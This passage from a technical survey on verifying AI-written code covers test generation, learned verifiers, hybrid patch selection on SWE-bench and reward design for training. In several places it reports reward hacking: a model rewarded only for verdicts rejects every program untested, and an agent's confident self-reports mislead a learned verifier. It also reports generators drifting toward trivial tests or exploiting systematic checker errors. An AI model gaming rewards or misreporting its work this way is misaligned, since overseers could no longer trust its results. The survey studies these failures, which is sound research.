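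The training reward depends mostly on the counterexample. For a wrong program, the right verdict alone earns 0.05 out of 1, while an input that breaks the program earns 0.75. The remaining 0.20 is for a generator that runs, a legal input and the right type of failure. When Deng and colleagues tried rewarding only the verdict, the model went from almost five tool calls per program to less than one, because 85% of the training programs were wrong and it could usually be right by rejecting every program without testing it. Its verdicts on a validation set were right only 56% to 58% of the time.

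Training with the full reward raised the share of wrong programs that ARBITER could break from 40.61% to 62.67%. On 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USACO contests, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.41% to 87.41%.

Deng and colleagues select a program by collecting one or eight verdicts from ARBITER on each candidate and choosing at random among the candidates accepted most often. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

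| Selection method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2 | 28.9 |
| General reward model | 68.0 | 29.3 |
| CodeT | 70.5 | 32.1 |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.4 | 34.1 |
| Agentic Verifier | 73.7 | 34.9 |
| ARBITER, one verdict | 82.6 | 43.6 |
| ARBITER, eight verdicts | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| Perfect selection | 86.3 | 50.0 |

The ARBITER and perfect-selection figures come from newly generated pools, and the methods used different amounts of computation, so small differences mean little. But one verdict per candidate achieved about 80% of the possible improvement on LiveCodeBench, while the selector from He, Wang and colleagues, which used model-written tests, achieved about a quarter on HumanEval+.

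During selection, nobody checks ARBITER's counterexamples. In training, a judge with a reference solution confirmed that each input was legal and broke the program, but a user has no such solution. The verdict is still a learned prediction, even though the model runs the program first. A failed search for a counterexample doesn't prove that a program is correct.

On the 630 harder USACO programs, ARBITER accepted 67% of the correct ones, and 83% of the programs it accepted were correct. Since a third of these programs were correct, it must have accepted about 7% of the wrong ones. If a generator were right 10% of the time, the same acceptance rates would mean that 53% of the accepted programs were correct.

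ARBITER's diagnosis also helps models repair programs. On the hardest USACO problems, Deng and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B submit up to eight revisions of a program and kept the best. The average score was 28.5 out of 100 when the model saw only its previous program, 35.5 with the official judge's verdict and score, and 39.1 with ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis. Adding the counterexample generator did not consistently improve the results.

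### When the code can't be run

All these methods run programs, which can be slow or require software that isn't available. Maimon and colleagues instead have a model predict the result. They use these predictions in the repair loop described earlier and to choose among independent candidates, keeping the program predicted to pass the most tests.

The model learned to predict outputs by training on plain explanations of real program runs, which a language model wrote from step-by-step records. Only explanations that ended with the right output were used. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct predictions. On CodeContests problems, the original CWM correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the version trained to both solve problems and predict outputs. Using predicted outputs to choose among programs raised success by 2 to 8 points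 over a single attempt, and using real execution did somewhat better.

These experiments used the public tests. Generated tests would add errors in the expected outputs to the errors in the predictions. If 88% of expected outputs and 80% of predictions are right, and the errors are independent, a correct program appears to pass a given test only about 70% of the time. The predictions are also less reliable for heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

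### Generated tests compared with a learned score

A learned verifier can choose much faster because it runs no code. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with generated tests using CURE, a method from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that trains one model to write both programs and tests. With eight candidates and eight generated tests per problem, CURE solved 43.63% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 37.7% for a general-purpose reward model.

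Zhu and colleagues' own reward model, CodeScaler, did about as well as CURE across four benchmarks. On Codeforces problems, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose a program, compared with 3.20 for CURE. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests, but running them still took 1.1 seconds. These timings exclude writing the candidate programs, which both methods need, so the complete search speeds up by less than a factor of ten.

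A general reward model can also become less reliable as the pool grows. When Ma and colleagues used one to choose among 64 programs from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top-scored program was correct less often than a random one on four of five benchmarks. On their Codeforces set, success fell from 39.7% to 34.4%. CodeT did better than random choice on all five.

Neither CodeScaler nor CURE removes the need for reliable tests, but both need them only once, during training, instead of for every new task.

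### When the tests share the generator's mistake

Running the code can make the final choice less accurate if the tests contain the same misunderstanding as the programs. Suppose µCode's search on the sorting task has only the faulty test that pairs "two one two" with "one two". The verifier picks a correct program 55% of the time and otherwise picks one that drops repeated words. The test rejects correct programs, so the search continues until it picks a wrong one or reaches its third pick, which it returns even if it fails. It therefore returns a correct program only if all three picks are correct, which happens 17% of the time. Without the test, the verifier's first pick would be correct 55% of the time.

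The experiments above suggest that this is not the usual case, since generated tests generally improved selection. But the gains are averages, so on some tasks the tests may have replaced a correct choice with a wrong one.

Writing more tests is a limited remedy. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, note that tests from one model tend to use similar inputs and give similar results. If k tests have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

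k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.3, sixteen tests are worth about 2.9, and no number of tests is worth more than 3.3.

They warn that a model rewarded for tests that programs pass will drift towards trivial tests. Instead, they reward a test for how much its results reveal about the programs' correctness, which they measure with trusted tests during training. They remove tests that repeat an input or give the same results as another test. Using their 7-billion-parameter model in CodeT raised success by 3.5 points.

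In the table of sorting programs, keeping only one test from each set with the same results would leave three tests: one that every program passes, one that only the correct programs pass, and one that only the wrong programs pass. Counting passed tests would then produce a tie, where before the wrong programs won. Grouping would still pick a wrong program, because there are three wrong programs and only two correct ones.

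Some failures can be detected even if the model has misunderstood the task. A program that crashes or runs out of time on a valid input is wrong whatever the expected output is. Such failures made up 23% to 35% of ARBITER's successful counterexamples, depending on the benchmark. The rest were wrong answers, which a system can recognise only if it has a reliable source for the correct output.

Generated tests are therefore better for ranking programs than for deciding when to stop a search. They can also show where more information is needed. If the candidates for the sorting task give different outputs for "two one two", the system could ask the user for the correct output, which would rule out every program that drops repeated words.

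## Combining scores and tests in repairs to real software

A coding agent that repairs an existing project usually has some reliable tests, but they seldom cover the bug it has to fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a description of an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It can search and edit the files and run commands before submitting a patch. The project's existing tests serve as regression tests, which show whether the patch breaks features that used to work, but not whether it fixes the bug, because the faulty code already passes them.

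µCode's stopping rule would be of little use with only these tests, since a patch that changes nothing but a comment would pass them and end the search. Systems for this setting instead collect a fixed number of attempts, rank the patches and submit one. The benchmark then judges that patch by running hidden tests.

Even a perfect selector would probably not reach 100%, because some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own runs of the benchmark, puts the error rate at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's later review suggests a higher rate.

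### Choosing among 26 attempts

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built µCode) compared tests with a learned verifier in this setting and then combined them. The agent was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate 3,321 successful sessions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one attempt per issue, it resolved 34.4% of the issues. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one was correct for 64.4%, so perfect selection would have almost doubled the success rate.

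To score patches by running them, the researchers trained a second model, the testing agent, to explore the project and write a script of ten tests for the issue. The score is

test score = number of generated tests passed, if no other candidate passes more regression tests; otherwise 0.

The learned verifier is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,700 sessions, half of them successful. It takes the issue, the agent's whole session and the patch as input, and its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to YES and NO, as with SWE-RM.

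Both methods improved with more attempts and then levelled off, at 43.7% for the tests and 42.8% for the learned verifier. The hybrid rule adds the two scores, but only for the n candidates that the learned verifier ranks highest:

hybrid score = learned score + test score, for the top n candidates; −∞ for the rest.

The test score is a whole number and the learned score lies between 0 and 1, so the learned score can't outweigh even one test. The learned score determines which patches make the top-n cut and breaks ties among those that do. Regression results are compared after the cut. If they were compared before it, the cut could remove the patch with the best regression result, and every remaining patch would get a test score of 0.

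In the invented example below, n is 4 and only patch B is correct.

| Patch | Learned score | Regression tests passed | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 50 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 6.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 50 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 8.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 50 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 8.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 48 of 50 | 9 of 10 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.10 | 50 of 50 | 9 of 10 | −∞ |

The learned verifier alone would choose A. The tests alone would discard D for breaking old features and choose E. The hybrid rule drops E because of its low learned score, ranks B and C above A because they pass more tests, and uses the learned score to choose B over C.

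With all 26 attempts, the hybrid resolved 51.0% of the issues. That is 55% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, compared with 31% for the tests and 28% for the learned verifier. In April 2025 this was the best result for a model with public weights. Agents have since passed 78%, so the experiment is now useful mainly for its comparison of selection methods.

### Ties, toxic tests and persuasive agents

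Generated tests often fail to separate correct patches from wrong ones. Jain, Singh and colleagues call a test distinguishing if at least one patch passes it and the passing patches are either all correct or all wrong. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Many tests passed on the faulty code, so they had not reproduced the bug. Many others failed even on the official fix, mainly because the tests had bugs.

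By this definition, a test that rejects 19 of 20 wrong patches doesn't count as distinguishing because it accepts one, although it would help a great deal with ranking. The share of distinguishing tests therefore tends to fall as the number of candidates grows.

Jain, Singh and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. The faulty sorting test from the previous section is an example. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues. When only one test in ten is useful, a single toxic test is enough to cancel its effect.

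The learned verifier almost always gives two patches different scores because its score is continuous, but the difference may be based on irrelevant features. To find out what the scores depend on, the researchers trained versions of the verifier with less of the session as input.

| What the verifier reads | Verdicts that are right | Issues resolved with 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and whole session | 71.8% | 42.8% |
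| Patch and session, without the agent's reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They conclude that the verifier depends heavily on cues such as the agent's stated reasoning. But removing the reasoning lowered performance by only 1.4 points, and removing the commands and their output as well lowered it by another 3.8. That output can include the results of tests the agent ran itself, which are real evidence about the patch.

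One example does fit their explanation. The verifier accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. The researchers examined the verifier's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Attention was highest on a list in which the agent claimed to have fixed the issue and handled the edge cases, and on a message announcing that the fix worked. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a score, but the example shows how an overconfident agent could mislead a verifier that reads its comments.

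Combining learned scores with tests works because their errors have different causes. An agent's confident message can distort the learned score, but it doesn't change whether the patch passes a test. The score is also unaffected by a faulty test.

The learned verifier's plateau at 42.8% is not a general limit. This verifier was trained on sessions of at most 32,000 tokens, and SWE-RM's results improved greatly when it could process longer ones. Tests might add less to a better verifier.

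### How much each part contributes

Jain, Singh and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the hybrid rule. One version used tests from Agentless, an earlier repair system that writes tests without having an agent explore the project.

| Selection method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Learned verifier only | 42.8% |
| Learned verifier and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Learned verifier, regression tests and Agentless tests | 48.8% |
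| Full hybrid without the top-n cut | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the learned verifier came from the project's existing regression tests. These tests can't confirm a fix, but they remove patches that break something else even though the verifier scores them highly. The testing agent's own tests added another 3.6 points, compared with 1.4 for tests from Agentless.

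The top-n cut added 1.2 points, or six issues. The researchers suggest that the cut limits the harm from toxic tests by applying them only to patches that already look good. Without the cut, patch E in the example above could have won because of one toxic test.

Running more tests can also help more than generating more patches. Raising the number of repair attempts from 16 to 21 increased the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times increased it to 49.3%, and a testing run usually costs less than a repair attempt.

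### When a score threshold hurts

The hybrid rule always submits a patch, but a score threshold can reject every patch and leave nothing to submit. Iyengar's threshold experiment, described earlier, used the attempts and verifier scores from *R2E-Gym*. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it accepted 77% of the correct patches (25.1/32.5).

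With several attempts, rejecting a correct patch does less harm, because another correct patch may be accepted. The calculation below illustrates this, assuming that every attempt has a 32.5% chance of being correct and that the system submits a random accepted patch. The lenient threshold accepts 77% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, and the strict threshold accepts 50% and 10%. All of these values except the 32.5% and the 77% are invented.

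| Attempts | No threshold | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 38.7% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.3% | 45.8% |
| 8 | 32.5% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 55.3% | 69.6% |

The lenient threshold helps from the second attempt, while the strict one does best only with eight or more attempts. The thresholds that Iyengar's planning method chose on the real data followed the same pattern.

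Strict thresholds are riskier than the table suggests because real issues differ in difficulty. This verifier accepts patches for easy issues more readily, so a strict threshold may reject every patch for a hard one. When Iyengar's method used the same acceptance rates for all issues, it selected too strict a threshold for 16 attempts. With shared rates, its choices averaged 2.4 points below the best available, compared with 0.3 points when the rates could vary by issue.

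With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scored patch did better than using any threshold, so a threshold makes sense mainly for a user who would rather receive no patch than a doubtful one.

### Rubrics written after reading the project

A checklist can replace the generated tests. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a rubric, a list of statements that should be true of a good patch. The statements concern the size and location of the change, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakening tests, and the expected behaviour when the code runs. Each has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a patch, without running it, and gives each statement a mark s of 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The patch's score is

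S = Σ w s / Σ w.

For the sorting task, a rubric might require that the program keep repeated words (weight 3), return the words in increasing order (weight 3) and leave other functions alone (weight 1). The program that drops repeated words would score 4/7, or 0.57. The rubric both lowers the score and identifies the fault, but only if its writer thought of repeated words.

The table compares this method with others on SWE-bench Verified, using 16 attempts per issue from two Qwen models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did the writing and judging for every method that required either.

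| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct score for the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics achieved 63% and 56% of the possible improvement over a random choice. *R2E-Gym*'s hybrid achieved 55% with much smaller models, so it is not clear that rubrics alone are better than a good combination of scores and tests. Raghavendra and colleagues also combined rubrics with generated tests, which led to better choices than either one alone.

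Reading the project makes the rubric's statements more specific. For one issue, a rubric written from the issue text alone required the patch to deal with the right part of the parser. After exploring the code, the model named the class and method the patch should add. Without access to the project, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Which model wrote the rubrics mattered more. With Qwen3-Coder's patches, the success rate was about 54% using rubrics from the strongest models and about 43% using rubrics from Qwen3-32B.

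The same detail can make a rubric unfair to a correct patch that solves the problem in another way. The human developers' fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, losing points mainly for where and how much they changed the code.

Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified the statements these patches had failed, using the official fix and tests as a reference. It judged 54% of them to be useful objections, most often that the patch missed the cause of the bug or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. A language model made these judgments, but human reviewers also object to many passing patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on a review by project maintainers that covered 95 of the benchmark's issues. (A PR,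 or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches with it cost $0.29 per issue. The alternatives that also needed an agent to explore the project cost more, at $0.52 for generated tests and $0.74 for the comparison with a model-written patch.

### Filtering attempts without reading them again

A learned verifier that reads whole sessions can cost as much as the agent that produced them. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. Generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and checking them took more than a million. The usual procedure has four stages:

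1. The learned verifier scores every attempt and keeps the better half.
2. Regression tests remove patches that break existing features.
3. Generated tests remove more patches.
4. The scores from the first stage decide among those that are left.

LatentSift replaces the first stage. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The agent has already computed these states while working on the issue, so no language model has to process the text again. LatentSift compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training sessions on other projects.

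The method compares the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received separately. At each step, it takes the distance to the nearest state from a failed session and subtracts the distance to the nearest state from a successful one. If those distances are 5 and 3, the margin is +2, which favours the attempt. The method averages the margins across steps, giving later steps more weight. For each of the three comparisons, it then ranks the attempts at the same issue on a scale from 0 to 1, and it keeps each attempt's lowest rank.

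Suppose an attempt ranks 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for output and 0.2 for commands. Its distance score is the lowest of the three, 0.2, so one bad part is enough to lower it. A small trained scorer also ranks the attempts from their hidden states, and the final score is the average of the two. If the scorer ranks this attempt 0.6, its final score is 0.4. The better half of the attempts goes on to the tests, and the learned verifier reads only the sessions that remain at the end.

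| Agent | Resolved, usual procedure | Resolved, LatentSift | Tokens for checking, usual procedure | Tokens for checking, LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.26% | 60.06% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
| R2EGym-32B | 46.56% | 47.73% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.21% | 54.21% | 930,000 | 467,000 |

The saving was between 49% and 62%, and the success rate did not fall for any of these three agents. The improvements were only four to six issues, which is weak evidence that LatentSift selects better. A smaller agent with 14 billion parameters did up to 0.33 points worse with LatentSift. When Han and colleagues replaced R2EGym-32B's own verifier with DeepSWE's, the usual procedure also reached 49.70%, so a better verifier helped more than the new filter.

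It is also easy to retain a correct patch when half of the attempts are kept. Among the issues that DeepSWE-Preview solved at least once in 16 attempts, a random half still contained a correct patch 93.2% of the time. LatentSift raised this to 97.7%, and the learned verifier to 97.4%. Simple filters are worth trying first. For R2EGym-32B, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps gave a final success rate of 47.60%, almost the same as LatentSift's 47.73%, although the same rule was less competitive for DeepSWE-Preview, at 58.39%.

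R2EGym-32B is the agent from the original hybrid experiment, where Jain, Singh and colleagues reported 49.4% with 16 attempts. Han and colleagues reran it with the original verifier and got 46.56%. They generated one set of tests per issue, which may explain part of the difference, because running the testing agent more times had improved results in the original experiment.

LatentSift requires access to the agent's hidden states. People who use a commercial model through its developer's interface normally don't have that access, so they would still have to pay for a verifier that reads the sessions.

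### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic described a similar procedure for the "high compute" scores it published in 2025. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, from May, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The company used no information from the hidden tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September, describes the same steps.

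| Model | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

This is the hybrid rule without generated tests, the version that took Jain, Singh and colleagues' agent from 42.8% to 47.4%. Selection removed 21% to 27% of each Claude model's failures, so it still helped when a single attempt already resolved three quarters of the issues. Both announcements omit the number of attempts and how Anthropic trained the scoring model, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or work out how much the regression tests contributed.

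The higher scores also didn't measure what a customer would get from one call to the model, so Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation "arguably misleading."

By November 2025, comparisons of Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark concerned how long the model worked on each attempt. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* cites Anthropic's figures, in which Opus 4.5 at high effort scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer output tokens. Anthropic still used parallel attempts for the result it reported on a two-hour engineering exam.

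Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.42% in February 2026, which Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* reports as an average over 25 trials without parallel sampling. The newer model's average attempt nearly matched the best result that selection achieved for Sonnet 4.5 five months earlier. This doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped using selection or reporting it for its 2026 models. The benchmark is now a poor way to find out, because many of the remaining failures at these success rates may come from faulty tasks that no selector can fix.

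## Training the generator on the programs the verifier selects

In the searches described so far, a wrong pick affects only one answer. µCode also uses its verifier during training, to choose the programs that the generator learns to imitate. A wrong pick there makes the generator more likely to write the same kind of wrong program on later tasks, and no selector can pick a correct program that the generator no longer writes.

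### µCode's training loop

Jain and colleagues repeat these steps in each round of training:

1. The generator attempts every training task over several turns. The researchers record each program, its test results and the history that the generator had read when it wrote the program.
2. They add these records to those from earlier rounds.
3. They train the verifier on all the recorded programs, using the test results as labels.
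4. The verifier scores every recorded program for a task, and the highest-scored one becomes the target for that task.
5. They fine-tune the generator to write this target from every recorded history of the task.

At the end, they keep the generator and verifier that did best on a validation set.

The fifth step is called relabelling because it replaces what the generator wrote in each situation with what it should have written. In the earlier task of checking whether a string reads the same backwards, a search that failed twice leaves three histories: the task alone, the task with the first failed program and its errors, and the task with both failed programs and their errors. If the verifier scores the correct program highest, the generator trains to write that program from each history. It learns both to solve the task on the first attempt and to recover after a failure.

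A program can become a target without passing any test. In the invented scores for that task, the program that compares only the first and last letters has 1.8 and the correct program has 1.5, so the wrong program would become the target for all three histories, including the two that show it failing on "abca".

Such an obvious error should be uncommon, because the verifier has just trained on these same programs and their labels. The risk is greater for tasks that the generator never solved. These tasks add nothing to the verifier's Bradley-Terry training, but one of their wrong programs still scores highest and becomes a training target for the generator.

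### Verified targets did worse than the verifier's choices

As a safeguard, the generator can be trained only on programs that passed every test. When Jain and colleagues tried this with the 1B model, it surprisingly made the generator worse. On MBPP, targets chosen by the learned verifier gave better results than targets known to be correct. Training on both sets together also did better than training on correct targets alone, and on HumanEval it did about as well as training on the verifier's targets.

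According to the µCode paper, the verifier's choices teach the generator to write programs with high scores and to make better use of error messages. The paper supports this by showing that µCode's success rate rises with each turn, while generators trained only on successful searches improve little after the first turn.

Other explanations are possible. Training only on correct programs probably leaves fewer tasks to learn from, because a task the generator never solved has no correct program to use as a target. A nearly correct program may still be useful as a target. The verifier may also give higher scores to clear, conventional programs, which are easier to imitate than an arbitrary correct one. Using the verifier to choose among the correct programs would test this last explanation, but none of the three versions did so.

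### Small and uneven gains

The table shows how the trained generators did without best-of-N. Each wrote one program per turn, for up to three turns, always taking the most probable next token. Multi-STaR, the main alternative that Jain and colleagues tested, trains the generator only on searches that ended in a correct program.

| Generator | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
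|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| µCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

µCode's training improved the 1B model by 6.1 points on HumanEval but made it 1.0 point worse on MBPP, although the training tasks came from MBPP. With the 8B model, the pattern was reversed. The 2.5-point loss on HumanEval is only four tasks, and the 6.1-point gain is ten.

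In the table, µCode ranges from 1.9 points worse than Multi-STaR to 4.6 points better. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that µCode beats methods based on test results "by a large margin".

Training helped more consistently when combined with the full search, which used five candidates per turn, the public test and a verifier trained for each generator. In that setting, µCode did better than the untrained model in all four cases, by 0.7 to 7.4 points. One reason may be that training on a single target per task makes the generator's random samples more reliable. The untrained 1B model solved 38.9% of MBPP tasks with its most probable programs but only 34.4% when the search picked candidates at random. After training, both figures were 37.9%.

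### Using scores as rewards

µCode's method is supervised learning: the verifier names one program and the generator copies it. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the programs. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the generator writes a group of programs for one task, and each receives a reward r. The program's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

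Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of four programs passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the correct program and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four fail, every reward is 0 and the generator learns nothing from the task. A learned verifier might score the four failed programs 5, 3, 3 and 1, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the highest-scored program, which is useful if that program is close to a solution and harmful if the verifier overrates it.

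Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 generators with GRPO on the 24,000 DeepCoder problems, using either test results or a reward model's scores. The table compares their reward model, CodeScaler, with two earlier ones, the general-purpose SkyworkRM and the code-specific AceCodeRM. The figures are averages over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. The second column shows how often each reward model picked a correct program from eight candidates written by a separate generator.

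| Source of reward | Picks correct program from eight | 8B generator after training | 14B generator after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Tests | – | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17% | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48% | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16% | 35.40% | – |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82% | 37.20% | – |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15% | 38.56% | 43.35% |

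The largest CodeScaler model did better than tests by 1.55 points with the smaller generator and 4.23 points with the larger. The two earlier reward models improved the untrained generators but did 0.95 to 7.68 points worse than tests.

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage to its more detailed rewards. CodeScaler still depended on tests, because it was trained on programs that the DeepCoder tests had labelled. The result shows that training a generator with a reward model learned from those labels can work better than using the test results directly as rewards.

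Once trained, the reward model can also score programs for problems that have no tests. The researchers added 20,000 problems written by a language model, which nearly doubled the number of problems but raised the 8B generator's average only from 38.56% to 39.60%. In the same experiment, when the generator was trained with SkyworkRM, its answers grew extremely long and their scores fell rapidly. With AceCodeRM, performance declined steadily.

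Part of CodeScaler's success comes from the syntax check described earlier. Adding this check to SkyworkRM raised the 8B generator's average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler added the remaining 6.6 points.

### Good selection does not guarantee good training

The same table shows that the reward model that is better at picking correct programs is not always better for training the generator. SkyworkRM picked correct programs more often than the two smaller CodeScaler models did, but it was a much worse source of rewards. Even with the syntax check, the generator trained on its rewards did worse than the one trained with the 1.7B CodeScaler model.

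Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers for coding agents. They were almost equally good at selection, raising the share of issues resolved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when each was used for reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with the first, while training with the second became unstable and then collapsed.

The two verifiers differed in ways that best-of-N doesn't measure. The first had an AUC 0.095 higher and about a third of the second's calibration error. In reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects the update, not just the highest. If a verifier scores a failed attempt above a successful one, part of the update goes in the wrong direction, even if best-of-N would have selected neither attempt.

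Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration also harms training. Their derivation uses a simple form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each update by the raw score. GRPO's group comparison removes some of this harm, because adding the same amount to every score or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. Calibration errors that differ between attempts at the same issue would still affect training. The experiment can't separate the two causes, since the second verifier was worse on both measures.

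Their final system, SWE-RM, combines the learned score with the test result. If S is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

- S + 1 if the tests show that the agent resolved the issue
- S − 0.5 if the agent did not finish
- S otherwise.

An attempt that passes the tests therefore gets between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails gets between 0 and 1. The verifier ranks the attempts within each group. An unfinished attempt with a high score can still get more than a finished one with a low score.

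This formula compensates for wrong rejections better than for wrong acceptances. A correct patch that fails the tests but has a verifier score of 0.9 still gets more than another failed patch scored 0.1. But a wrong patch that passes the tests gets 1.1 even if its verifier score is 0.1, which is more than the correct patch gets.

The agent trained with a reward that combined test results and the learned score resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% when trained with test results alone. Training with the learned score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result.

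The combination was also best on four other benchmarks, while a poorly calibrated verifier did far worse. On Terminal Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the success rate was 32.5% with the combined reward, 30.0% with tests alone and 15.0% with the poorly calibrated verifier. That verifier had trained on only 5,000 examples, so poor calibration may not fully explain its result.

### When errors are random

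Accepting wrong programs usually does more harm to training than rejecting correct ones, but the difference depends heavily on whether the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that strike programs at random. If the checker accepts a share τ of correct programs and a share f of wrong ones, the direction of learning depends on

J = τ − f.

J is the share of correct programs that the tests accept minus the share of wrong programs they accept. Tests that accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones have a J of 0.85. When J is above 0, correct programs get higher rewards on average, and the generator improves. At 0 the generator learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. In the theory, a positive J below 1 slows training but doesn't change the final result. Experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the predicted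 switch between improvement and decline at J = 0.

The formula for J treats the two errors alike, but their effects on GRPO differ. Rad and colleagues show that correct programs have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

J / √(s(1 − s)), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

is the share of all programs that the checker accepts. The table applies this to two checkers with J = 0.7, on a hard task where 10% of programs are correct and an easy one where 90% are.

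| Checker | Difference in advantage, hard task | Difference in advantage, easy task |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Rejects 30% of correct programs | 2.74 | 1.45 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong programs | 1.45 | 2.74 |

Wrong acceptances are more harmful than wrong rejections on the hard task, because many wrong programs receive the same reward as the few correct ones. The opposite is true on the easy task.

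Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that the trained generator reached 20.8% without verifier errors. With J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances should do more harm in these experiments, because the model failed most tasks even after clean training. But the 1.4-point difference is small compared with the losses of 4.8 and 6.2 points relative to training without errors.

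Random errors in test results can do little harm if they affect a whole group of programs in the same way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for a group. With 20% of groups reversed, the average result was within one point of clean training, although the true loss could be larger given the margin of error. Each reversed group pushes the generator in exactly the wrong direction, but the other groups outnumber it. Reversing the results of 10% of individual programs did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

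### When the generator can learn to cause the errors

Real verifiers make systematic errors. For example, a test that doesn't check repeated words accepts the faulty sorting program every time, so the generator can learn to write that program.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies such systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format. Training took longer but ended at about the same accuracy.

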